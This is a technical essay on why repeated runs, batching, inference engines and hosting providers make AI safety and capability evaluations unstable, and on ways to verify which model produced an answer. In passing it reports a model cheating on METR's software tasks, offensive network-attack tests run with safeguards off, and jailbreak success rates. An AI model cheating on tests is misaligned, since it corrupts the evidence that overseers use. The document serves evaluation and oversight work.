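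The right rule depends on the danger. An attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise success needs the model to succeed only once, so counting tasks solved at least once is reasonable. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of approximating the full capability an adversary could extract. If a failed attack would alert the defenders, the average success rate is more relevant.

A precautionary rule such as "any of five runs" is also legitimate. It raises a false alarm 41% of the time for this model, but it will rarely miss a model that is really above the threshold. The developer can weigh the two error rates before the test.

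They stop being valid if the developer picks the rule after seeing the scores. Suppose a slightly stronger model always passes 65 tasks and passes each of another 50 half the time, for an expected score of 45%. It reaches the threshold in 56% of single runs. If the developer treats every such result as a possible fluke, repeats the test up to twice and accepts the first score below 45%, the model reaches the threshold only 17% of the time. This can happen without bad faith, because people look harder for mistakes in results that would delay a release.

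The plan should therefore state the number of runs or a fixed rule for when to stop, how to combine the runs, the serving conditions, the judge, and how to treat interrupted runs. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Basing the decision to stop on precision leaves much less room for bias than stopping when the result is convenient.

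OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed each threshold decision from "additional informational assessments". If the developer separates them before seeing the results, it is harder to choose favourable tests afterwards.

A fixed rule can't replace judgement entirely. METR, an independent evaluator, tried to measure the length of the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. Counting it as failure gave 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.

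METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave it a number to report. Instead, it said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement, but still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other evidence can sometimes settle the question when a score can't, but a developer who overrides a rule fixed in advance should publish both the original result and the reason for overriding it.

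### Long agent tasks

An agent works on a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. If one changed token leads it to run a different command, it sees a different result and may act differently from then on. Patodiya found this in tests of small dense models when only prefix caching changed.

Small changes in per-step reliability can also greatly change how often an agent completes a long task. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. An agent that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes the task 52% of the time. If its per-step success rate falls to 96%, its completion rate falls to 27%. Real agents can often recover from a failed step, so the effect is usually weaker than this.

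AISI tests agents on simulated company networks, including "The Last Ones", which requires a 32-step attack. AISI first reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In later testing, the model succeeded in 6 of 10 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026).

If the rule had been "solves the network in at least half of ten attempts", the model would have failed the first time and passed the second. But two sets of ten runs, each with a true success rate of 45%, would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence that anything about the model or the test had changed. The counts also combine the effects of sampling and serving conditions, so we can't tell from them how much the server contributed.

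Partial credit gives more information from the same number of runs. In the first test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI also plots the range between the best and worst run at each level of token use. However, the 320 step results from ten runs are not independent, because an agent that gets stuck early can't complete the later steps. If the correlation between steps in the same run were 0.5, the correction that Kaur describes would make the 320 results equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

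A threshold that requires only that a model *can* do something is easier to meet. Mythos Preview would have met it with its first success. OpenAI's definition of Critical sets this kind of threshold, since it doesn't specify how often an attack has to succeed. Ten failed attempts wouldn't rule out the capability, because the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

### The network tests of December 2026

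The results on AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, were much clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had not planted a way in, and they had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

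Twelve successes out of twelve imply, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. For GPT-6 Astra the lower bound is 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. How that run is counted does not change the conclusion here, but it might if the score were near a threshold.

A typical (median) attack by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and consumed 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). In Chu and colleagues' dense models, the first token changed by batching typically appeared within a few hundred tokens. Even if Astra's output was much more stable, and most of the 73.1 million were tokens it read, no two runs would be likely to match. The agents still reached the same goal, so a pass/fail result can be stable even when the transcript varies, at least when a model is well above the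 level the task requires.

The repeats also help distinguish a typical run from an exceptional one. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, whereas the median cost was $168. At that median price, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, which seems cheap for a decision about releasing a leading model. For a model with a success rate near 50%, using 100 runs instead of ten would reduce the standard deviation of the measured rate from about 16 percentage points to 5.

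### Is a large margin enough?

This variation often doesn't matter when the model is far from the threshold. In the 200-task example, a model with an expected score of 30% would have to score 15 points higher to reach the threshold, which is more than eight standard deviations. Differences between model generations can also be much larger than the noise. On the scenarios where GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, Irregular measured 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No realistic number of verdict flips would turn 12 successes on Zero Energy into a failure.

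But models keep improving, so one will eventually come close to any threshold that earlier models were far below. Models released together can also fall on different sides of a threshold. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement but the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A developer can build in a margin by starting precautions at an alarm score below the real threshold. Suppose the threshold is 45%, and the developer wants at most a 1% chance of missing a model whose expected score is exactly that. With the same 50 unstable tasks, the alarm score has to be about 4 points below the threshold for a single run, or 2 points below for the mean of five. Some models will score close to the alarm score, but mistakes there are less serious. A false alarm leads to extra tests, and a model that scores just below the alarm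 score is probably still below the real threshold.

Margins also become less informative when a test is too easy. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber test suites, even with a token limit. Two models that both score 99% could differ greatly in ability. AISI warned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

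The most serious problem is a systematic shift, which moves every run in the same direction. On Zero Energy, a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. All the runs shared this advantage, so a hundred more would have made the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Other conditions may have worked against the models. Thesis9 reports that, according to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

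Such shifts can be larger than any reasonable margin. In a test described in Luv Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models*, the dense Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% on school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the lower limit cut off 59% of the answers. In another test, Verma applied three rules for extracting the final number to the same outputs, and the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Repeating either test would have given nearly the same wrong score each time. Changing the inference engine can also shift scores by several points.

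Shared serving conditions can have the same effect on a mixture-of-experts model. In the example of the busy and quiet server, suppose the tester makes all five runs at a quiet time. The mean will be close to 40% and will almost never reach 45%. The tester would see five consistent scores and might take them as a sign of reliability. At a busy time, the mean of five runs would reach 45% about 53% of the time. A server that lets tokens use experts loaded for other requests could produce higher scores when busy.

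### Comparing the same tasks under two conditions

To detect such a shift, a tester has to change the condition deliberately. It also helps to compare the results task by task, which Verma's book treats as a separate measurement from counting changed texts. Suppose the model attempts the 200 tasks once on a quiet server and once on a busy one, with these results:

| | Passed on busy server | Failed on busy server |
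|---|---|---|
| **Passed on quiet server** | 73 | 7 |
| **Failed on quiet server** | 18 | 102 |

The score rises from 40% to 45.5%. If the tester treats the two runs as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so a rise of 5.5 points looks like noise. But 175 tasks had the same result both times and tell us nothing about the direction of the shift. With *u* tasks changing from fail to pass and *d* changing from pass to fail, the standard error for paired results is

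$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(u+d) - \frac{(u-d)^2}{n}}$$

or about 2.5 points here. If each of the 25 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur only about 4% of the time.

That is reasonable evidence of a shift if the tasks change independently. But a shared seed or a temporary server condition could change many of them together and produce the same split by chance in one pair of runs. The tester should repeat the comparison several times, alternating between the two conditions. If the shift persists, averaging the conditions would hide it. A threshold meant to catch dangerous capabilities should apply to the higher score, because an attacker can choose to send requests when the server is busy.

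## Is the evaluated model the deployed model?

Developers usually publish safety results under the name of the model they release. The tested and deployed systems often share weights, but the same weights can behave differently on different software, and few publications give enough detail to check whether the two systems match. The main comparison of inference engines used three dense and two sparse open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The comparison of hosting companies used large open mixture-of-experts models. The best account of faults in a live service comes from Anthropic, which doesn't disclose its models' architecture.

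### Four things that "the same model" can mean

A developer who says "we tested the model that we deployed" could be making any of four claims:

1. The tested and deployed systems have the same weights.
2. They also perform the same computation, with the same precision, kernels, expert capacity and routing rules.
3. They give the same answers to the same prompts with the same probabilities.
4. The safety conclusions from the test hold for the deployed system.

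In the notation *F*(*x*; *M*, *D*; *B*) for a server's output, the first claim is that *M* is the same, and the second is that *M* and *D* are both the same. The third concerns the probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, averaged over the batch conditions that the server meets in use:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} \Pr(B = b)\; P(y \mid x;\, M, D, b)$$

Each of the first three claims can be true while the next is false. For example, Hayes and colleagues changed Mixtral's computation without changing its weights by giving its experts a capacity limit.

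Two servers with the same weights and software can give different answers if they get different traffic, because traffic affects Pr(*B* = *b*). In 2025, Anthropic found a fault in its servers that produced wrong results only at certain batch sizes. Tests on a server with identical software would have missed the fault if they never ran at those sizes.

Even if a model fails at the same rate in testing and after release, that rate can support different conclusions in the two settings. Suppose an agent runs a destructive command in one in 1,000 tasks. A tester who sees this happen once in a sealed environment might reasonably call the risk acceptable, but a company that runs a million tasks on its live customer database can expect about 1,000 such commands.

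The fourth claim matters most, and it can be true even if the others are false. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are different models, but both solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run, so a tester would have drawn the same conclusion from either.

### The same weights in six programs

Pape and colleagues ran identical weights in five inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and in Hugging Face Transformers, which served as the reference. They kept the prompts, number format, hardware and requested decoding settings the same. The largest differences were for a dense reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

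| Program | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Science questions (GPQA), % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.5 | 33.3 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 33.8 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 31.8 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 31.3 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 35.9 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 27.3 |

The 16.6-point gap between Transformers and Ollama on GSM8K is the largest in the main comparison, which used an H100 GPU. On L40 GPUs, the same model's scores on that test differed by up to 17.2 points. Gaps this large aren't typical, since four of the six engines in the table were within 0.25 points of each other in mathematics. LMDeploy came second to last in mathematics but first in science, so it isn't simply a worse engine.

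The two sparse models, both versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, did not stand out from the dense ones. Their scores varied between programs by less than 0.4 points on GSM8K. On GPQA, their scores varied by 3.5 and 5.3 points, while those of the three dense models varied by 3.5 to 8.6 points.

In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, the five models ranked as they did in Transformers. In the remaining combination, two models with similar scores swapped places. A small change in score between engines can also move a model across a safety threshold.

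Testers have a practical reason not to use Transformers, the reference program. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it produced about 12 tokens per second, compared with 137 for SGLang. A tester who used Transformers would wait about 11 times as long and would still be testing different software from what most companies deploy.

### Wrong defaults and numerical drift

Ordinary configuration mistakes explain most of the largest gaps. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token even when Pape and colleagues set it to leave the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In its usual form, the penalty divides a positive score by 1.1, so a score of 14.2 drops to 12.9. This drop of 1.3 is about 20 times the smallest non-zero change in the logit gap that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw from batching in bfloat16. The penalty is especially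 harmful for mathematics problems, because their solutions have to repeat numbers and symbols.

For Llama 3.1 8B, removing the extra token raised Ollama's GSM8K score by 8.3 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 1.7. Together, these gains almost equal the 9.9-point gap between Ollama and the reference. For the DeepSeek model, the two corrections added 7.4 and 11.7 points when made separately. These sum to more than the gap, so the two faults must partly overlap in their effects. LMDeploy also added the extra token for this model, and removing it closed 4.7 of the 4.9 points between LMDeploy and the reference.

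After these corrections, differences in arithmetic remain. Turning off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points in Ollama, a net gain of seven out of 198 questions, but lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp, a net loss of one. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimization that consistently helped or hurt.

A tester can fix a wrong default by comparing the exact tokens and settings that reach the model. Numerical drift is harder to remove because it comes from the kernels that make the engine fast. Sampling doesn't average out either problem. The gaps between engines were nearly the same at temperature 0.7 as at temperature zero.

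### The 8.9-point jailbreak difference

Pape and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench on two dense models. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks in every program, with an attack success rate of 2% in vLLM. The DeepSeek model's rate was 51.8% in vLLM and varied by 8.9 points across the six programs.

This is direct evidence that the engine can change a safety score, but the cause is unclear. The researchers corrected the defaults only in the mathematics and science tests, so a repetition penalty could have caused much of the difference in the jailbreak test.

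The gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is also usually larger than the gap between two scores. If any two engines disagreed at random on a quarter of 100 verdicts, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 9 points. This is only an illustration, because the study doesn't report how many verdicts differed. But the 8.9-point gap could arise without any engine being generally less safe, and another set of 100 prompts might rank the engines differently.

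A company that tested the DeepSeek model in one engine and deployed it in another could still publish a rate that is wrong by several points. More runs in the test engine wouldn't reveal the error. In vLLM, the standard deviation over repeated runs was only 1.1 points.

### How often researchers name the engine

Pape and colleagues surveyed more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 to find out whether readers could spot such a mismatch. A language model picked out 9,018 in which the researchers had run open models themselves, and people checked a random sample of its decisions.

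Three quarters of those papers linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that didn't, only 36% named the engine in the text. Another 460 linked to a repository that was empty, had been deleted or contained no code, and 39% of these papers named the engine. About 1,700 papers, or 19% of the total, therefore provided neither usable code nor the name of the engine.

Having code doesn't always solve the problem. Only 3,860 of the 9,018 papers, or 43%, had a GitHub repository that listed the software it needed, and such lists don't always give version numbers. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the survey covered only code on GitHub.

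Pape and colleagues recommend that people who run a model themselves report the engine and its version, the exact weights and precision, the hardware, the prompt format and the optimization settings. For a hosted model, they recommend recording the date and any "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the provider changes its system.

### One open model, many providers

Most users of large open models rent access from a hosting provider. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares these providers on GPQA, using GPT-OSS 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-235B-A22B and two versions of Kimi K2. All are mixture-of-experts models, so the comparison is closer to current large-scale serving than the tests on small dense models. GLM-4.6 ran on 15 providers, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

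Epoch AI averaged four runs per provider and found that results differed between providers for every model. It concluded that, especially for open models, the choice of provider causes more variation in results than anything else about how testers access a model. Small gaps between providers could still be noise. In a separate test of GPT-OSS with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

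The errors Epoch AI could identify had little to do with rounding or routing. Some providers returned empty answers or cut them off early. Others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, or rejected requests when too many arrived. When Epoch AI reached Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting for how long GPT-OSS should reason was lost, so the model performed the same at all three settings.

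Epoch AI counted a request as failed if it still returned an error after three retries, so its scores measure a provider's reliability as well as the model's answers. An unreliable provider would make a model look less capable on science questions, where an empty answer counts as wrong, but could make it look safer on a safety test if a careless judge counted empty answers as refusals of harmful requests.

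Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is a problem for safety testers, who face the most pressure to publish in the weeks after a release, when the serving software has the most bugs. Asking a provider which number format it uses helps only a little. The programmer Simon Willison notes that hosted models can perform unpredictably even when users know how far the provider has compressed the weights.

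### When the developer's own servers go wrong

Renting a model from its developer avoids some of these problems, but developers make serving errors too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The company runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same response quality on each. This is a weaker goal than running the same computation on each, which would hardly be possible with three kinds of chip.

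The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5. After a routine load-balancing change, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one misdirected message. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

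The second fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The third bug shows how the batch can affect a model's output even when the weights don't change. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was meant to be inaccurate only about improbable tokens, but a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until August 26, when Anthropic removed the workaround in the belief that the underlying problem was fixed.

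Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks and safety evaluations, did not catch the degradation that users were reporting, perhaps partly because only a fraction of requests were affected. Suppose a fault lowers the pass rate on affected requests from 80% to 60%. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.16 points, which is too small to detect on a 500-prompt test with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If it affects 16%, the score falls by 3.2 points, which a single run could still miss. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server, so a tester could have spent a whole session on servers that worked properly.

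Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run quality checks continuously on its production systems. Such checks address the question more directly than a single test before release because they test the system that serves users.

Changes outside the model can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about worse answers to three changes in the company's products, and finds that its API and inference systems were unaffected. A tester using the API would not have seen the problem Claude Code users had.

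### What system cards and laws require

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, don't always describe the released version. In its card for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, OpenAI warned that exact scores in production could change with system updates, the final parameters and the system prompt. Anthropic reported in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that it tested several snapshots of the model for dangerous capabilities, including versions without the usual training to refuse. Testing those versions is sensible because a model that doesn't refuse reveals more of what it can do. But a refusal rate measured on an early snapshot would be much weaker evidence about the released model.

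OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also applies when the company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, for example by allowing users to fine-tune it. Probably no one would count a faster kernel as such a change.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for evaluations that are reproducible and remain valid outside the test environment. Test conditions should match the expected use, for instance by giving the model equivalent tools. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

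Neither text sets rules for inference engines, number formats, expert capacity or batch sizes. Compressing the weights to 4 bits arguably modifies a model substantially, but SB 53 as signed doesn't define substantial modification. A developer could therefore follow both texts in good faith while testing on one serving stack and deploying on another.

### Comparing answers statistically

An outsider with access only to a model's answers can test the third claim, that two systems give the same answers with the same probabilities. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and from the service. A function *k* measures how similar two texts are, for example by counting the positions at which their characters match. The tester then calculates

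$$\Delta = \mathrm{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathrm{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}[k(y, z)]$$

where *y* and *y*′ are answers from the trusted copy, and *z* and *z*′ are answers from the service. If both have the same distribution, Δ is zero apart from sampling error. To judge whether a positive value is just chance, the tester mixes the answers, divides them at random into two groups many times, and checks how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones.

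In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied a test of this kind to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, which are dense. Answers from 11 of the services had a different distribution from answers generated with the weights Meta released.

These tests are good at detecting broad changes, such as heavy compression, but poor at detecting changes that affect few responses. A tester needs about 1,500 responses from each system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harmful-answer rate of 0.2% from one of 1%, and about 39,000 from each to distinguish 0.2% from 0.3%.

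Legitimate differences in kernels shift the probabilities slightly, so a test with enough samples will find a statistically significant difference between almost any two serving stacks. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand how large a difference matters for safety. Closed models are also harder to test because only the developer has a trusted copy.

### Recomputing an answer with some tolerance

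With the weights, a checker can feed an answer back into the model and see whether the model would have written it. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together. At temperature zero, a simple rule accepts a token if its recomputed score is within a tolerance τ of the highest score:

$$\max_j z_j - z_{\text{sent}} \le \tau$$

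The checker needs a tolerance because its hardware or batch size may differ from the server's. A tolerance of zero would make it reject many answers from honest providers, while a large one would let a dishonest provider substitute a similar model.

Sparse models make this choice harder. Ma and colleagues found about 250 large discrepancies per million tokens between two engines. At that rate, 22% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one, so a checker shouldn't reject an answer for a single large discrepancy. Averaging over many tokens works better, although the *DiFR* method still had trouble with a sparse model when the GPU type was uncertain.

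A check that tolerates small score differences can miss a change in a safety test's verdict. In the earlier example of the locked door, the scores for the openings "I" (a refusal) and "First" (an answer) were only 0.1 apart. A tolerance of 0.2 accepts both, so the check would pass whether the server refused or complied. Passing would show that the answer plausibly came from the right weights, but not that the tester would have got the same verdict.

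Other researchers are looking for checks that don't require anyone to repeat the whole computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, replace a full cryptographic proof with checks on a random sample. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adapts techniques that let a server compute on data it can't read. Both aim to use less computation than a full proof, but they offer different guarantees from one.

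### Proving which weights produced a reply

Full proofs have become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the company released on November 2 with collaborators from several universities and companies. It uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that is easy to check and doesn't reveal secret data, here the provider's weights.

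The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. After answering a request, it can produce a proof that those weights generated the reply from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, reply and proof can check the proof without seeing the weights. If an evaluator records the commitment during a safety test, users can later check whether a reply came from the weights that were tested.

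The main test used Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token. FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, and its cost depends on the active parameters instead of the total. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

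| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

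An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds at full speed, which it reaches only by proving requests together after the server has answered them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 takes about 220 seconds and that a single request runs at only 17 tokens per second, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens.

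The 72-fold figure compares FlashProve with vLLM running the model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. Ticong writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with the time vLLM takes to process input text. Generating text takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead relative to generation may be lower.

### Which computation does FlashProve prove?

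FlashProve proves a substitute computation that uses 4-bit weights, integer arithmetic and deterministic decoding, not the fast computation that a normal server performs. Integers suit the proof system. They also avoid the rounding problem, because the order of addition doesn't change an exact sum.

The substitute integer model can choose different tokens from the server. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Under a strict rule requiring that match, an honest provider using ordinary software would have failed every time. FlashProve also has a looser rule that accepts some other tokens, but this weakens the guarantee in the same way as tolerance does in recomputation.

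If a provider served the integer version to its users, the proof would cover the computation that produced the reply. However, evaluators would have to test that version instead of relying only on safety results from the usual floating-point version, because a 4-bit integer version might refuse different requests.

The proof covers at most 1,024 tokens of context, which is enough for many single questions but not for agents, whose runs can use tens of millions of tokens.

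The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the protocol's security properties and write a slow reference verifier. Its faster C++ verifier agreed with the Lean version on every test proof but lacks the same formal guarantee. Help Net Security notes that the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The public code is an unmaintained research project, and Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use it in Claude.

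Providers would need to prove only a sample of their replies. At a 72-fold overhead, proving one request in 100 would add about 72% to GPU time, and proving one in 1,000 would add about 7%. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The provider must not know in advance which requests the checker will choose. Because FlashProve works after replies are sent, the checker could wait until then to choose.

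Special hardware offers a way to check the serving software. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes confidential computing as a feature of modern processors and some AI chips. It lets a machine produce evidence that nobody has tampered with the code it is running. An evaluator could record that evidence along with the commitment to the weights, and a user could look for the same pair after release. A match would be good evidence for the second claim, that the computation is the same. Answers could still differ on a server with a capacity limit, because the other requests in the batch would differ.

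## Can inference be made deterministic, and would that settle the matter?

A server can return the same text every time if its kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Two popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have a mode for this that works with some large mixture-of-experts models, but it is slower. A full expert can still drop tokens in this mode, and a safety test run in it may be testing a configuration that users never encounter. The published measurements of the slowdown come from small dense models and a few large mixture-of-experts models. The work on logit gaps used only dense models, and none of the engineering papers measured refusals.

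### Fixing the order of addition

According to Thinking Machines Lab, only normalisation (which rescales each token's vector), matrix multiplication, and attention need new kernels, because only these operations add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation is the easiest operation to make deterministic. The kernel assigns each token's vector to one core, which does the whole sum. Each core works through several vectors in turn when the batch is large, and spare cores stay idle when it is small, so the sums are never split. The lost speed is tolerable because small batches finish quickly anyway.

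For matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a large GPU. Ordinary libraries then split the sums or switch to a smaller hardware instruction, which may add the numbers in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch. This made the lab's version about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a 63% loss of speed with the lab's kernels on one layer of the dense Llama 3.1 8B.

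Attention is harder because the sum covers all the earlier tokens in a request, and one core would be too slow for long texts. The kernel has to split the sum across cores, so the lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. With 1,000 stored tokens, an ordinary kernel might cut four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. The batch-invariant kernel always cuts three pieces of 256 and one of 232. It also stores new tokens alongside the cached ones before it starts, so the pieces fall in the same places whether or not the server had cached part of the text.

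In a mixture-of-experts layer, if 256 requests each send a token to 8 of 128 experts, an expert gets 16 tokens on average, but the actual number depends on what the other requests contain. A kernel that adapts to that number could add values in a different order. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) examines released kernels and lists this as a structural risk, but confirms no violation in mixture-of-experts kernels.

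### What it costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from the dense Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, which is 62% longer than ordinary vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for the same model with the faster two of three attention kernels.

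The slowdown can be much larger on big mixture-of-experts models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut throughput by up to 74% in tests on Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, 300 requests modelled on real traffic took 37 seconds normally and 124 seconds in batch-invariant mode.

Some of the overhead of deterministic inference comes from immature engineering. DeepSeek-AI built two attention kernels for *DeepSeek-V4*. One keeps each request on a single core, and the other spreads the last few requests over several cores but adds in the same order as the first. The report describes the remaining overhead during generation as negligible and says the new matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual split method in most major scenarios. These are the developer's own claims, and the report gives no timing for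 the whole system, but they suggest that a company willing to write kernels for its own model can avoid most of the overhead.

The slowdown matters less to testers than to providers. A tester can usually wait four times as long for a few thousand answers, but a provider can't easily buy four times as many chips. Deterministic requests also slow down ordinary ones running alongside them. When Gond and colleagues added one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones in SGLang, all eleven had to use the slow kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 for eleven ordinary requests.

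### Which models and machines the deterministic modes cover

The first version of SGLang's deterministic inference, which LMSYS announced in September 2025, supported only dense models on one or two GPUs, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. vLLM's batch invariance feature is still in beta, but *Batch Invariance* lists DeepSeek-V3 and R1, both sizes of GPT-OSS, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, including an 8-bit version, as tested.

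When several GPUs share a layer, they have to add up their partial results. vLLM now does this in a fixed order, except for data whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, which none of the tested models produce. However, the order on four GPUs may differ from the order on eight, so a tester should still use the same number of GPUs as the deployment.

Users have reported varying answers even with deterministic settings on. One SGLang user ran a Qwen3.5 model of about 400 billion parameters in 8 bits on eight GPUs, with the deterministic mode on, and got a different answer when the batch size grew from 32 to 33. *Why nemotron 3 NVFP4 models are not deterministic using vLLM?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes two different answers to one prompt from Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model in Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4 format. The batch-invariant setting was on and the server handled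 one request at a time, so batching can't have been the cause. The 8-bit version of the model gave repeatable answers.

A kernel whose order of addition varies from run to run, or perhaps text cached from the first run, is a likelier explanation than the lower precision of 4-bit weights, which a forum user blamed. Coarse rounding is as repeatable as fine rounding if the order of addition stays the same. vLLM's task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, marks NVFP4 and prefix caching as "nice to have", so the setting probably never covered this case. These are two isolated reports, and they don't establish how common such failures are.

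*Vosti* (2026) tested the two modes more systematically by varying the batch size, how the server divides long prompts, the reuse of cached text, and whether the server computed a token while reading or generating. Both modes produced mismatched scores. The paper describes the mismatches as limits of the modes' scope and not necessarily bugs, since a mode that is independent of the batch can still depend on other things the server varies.

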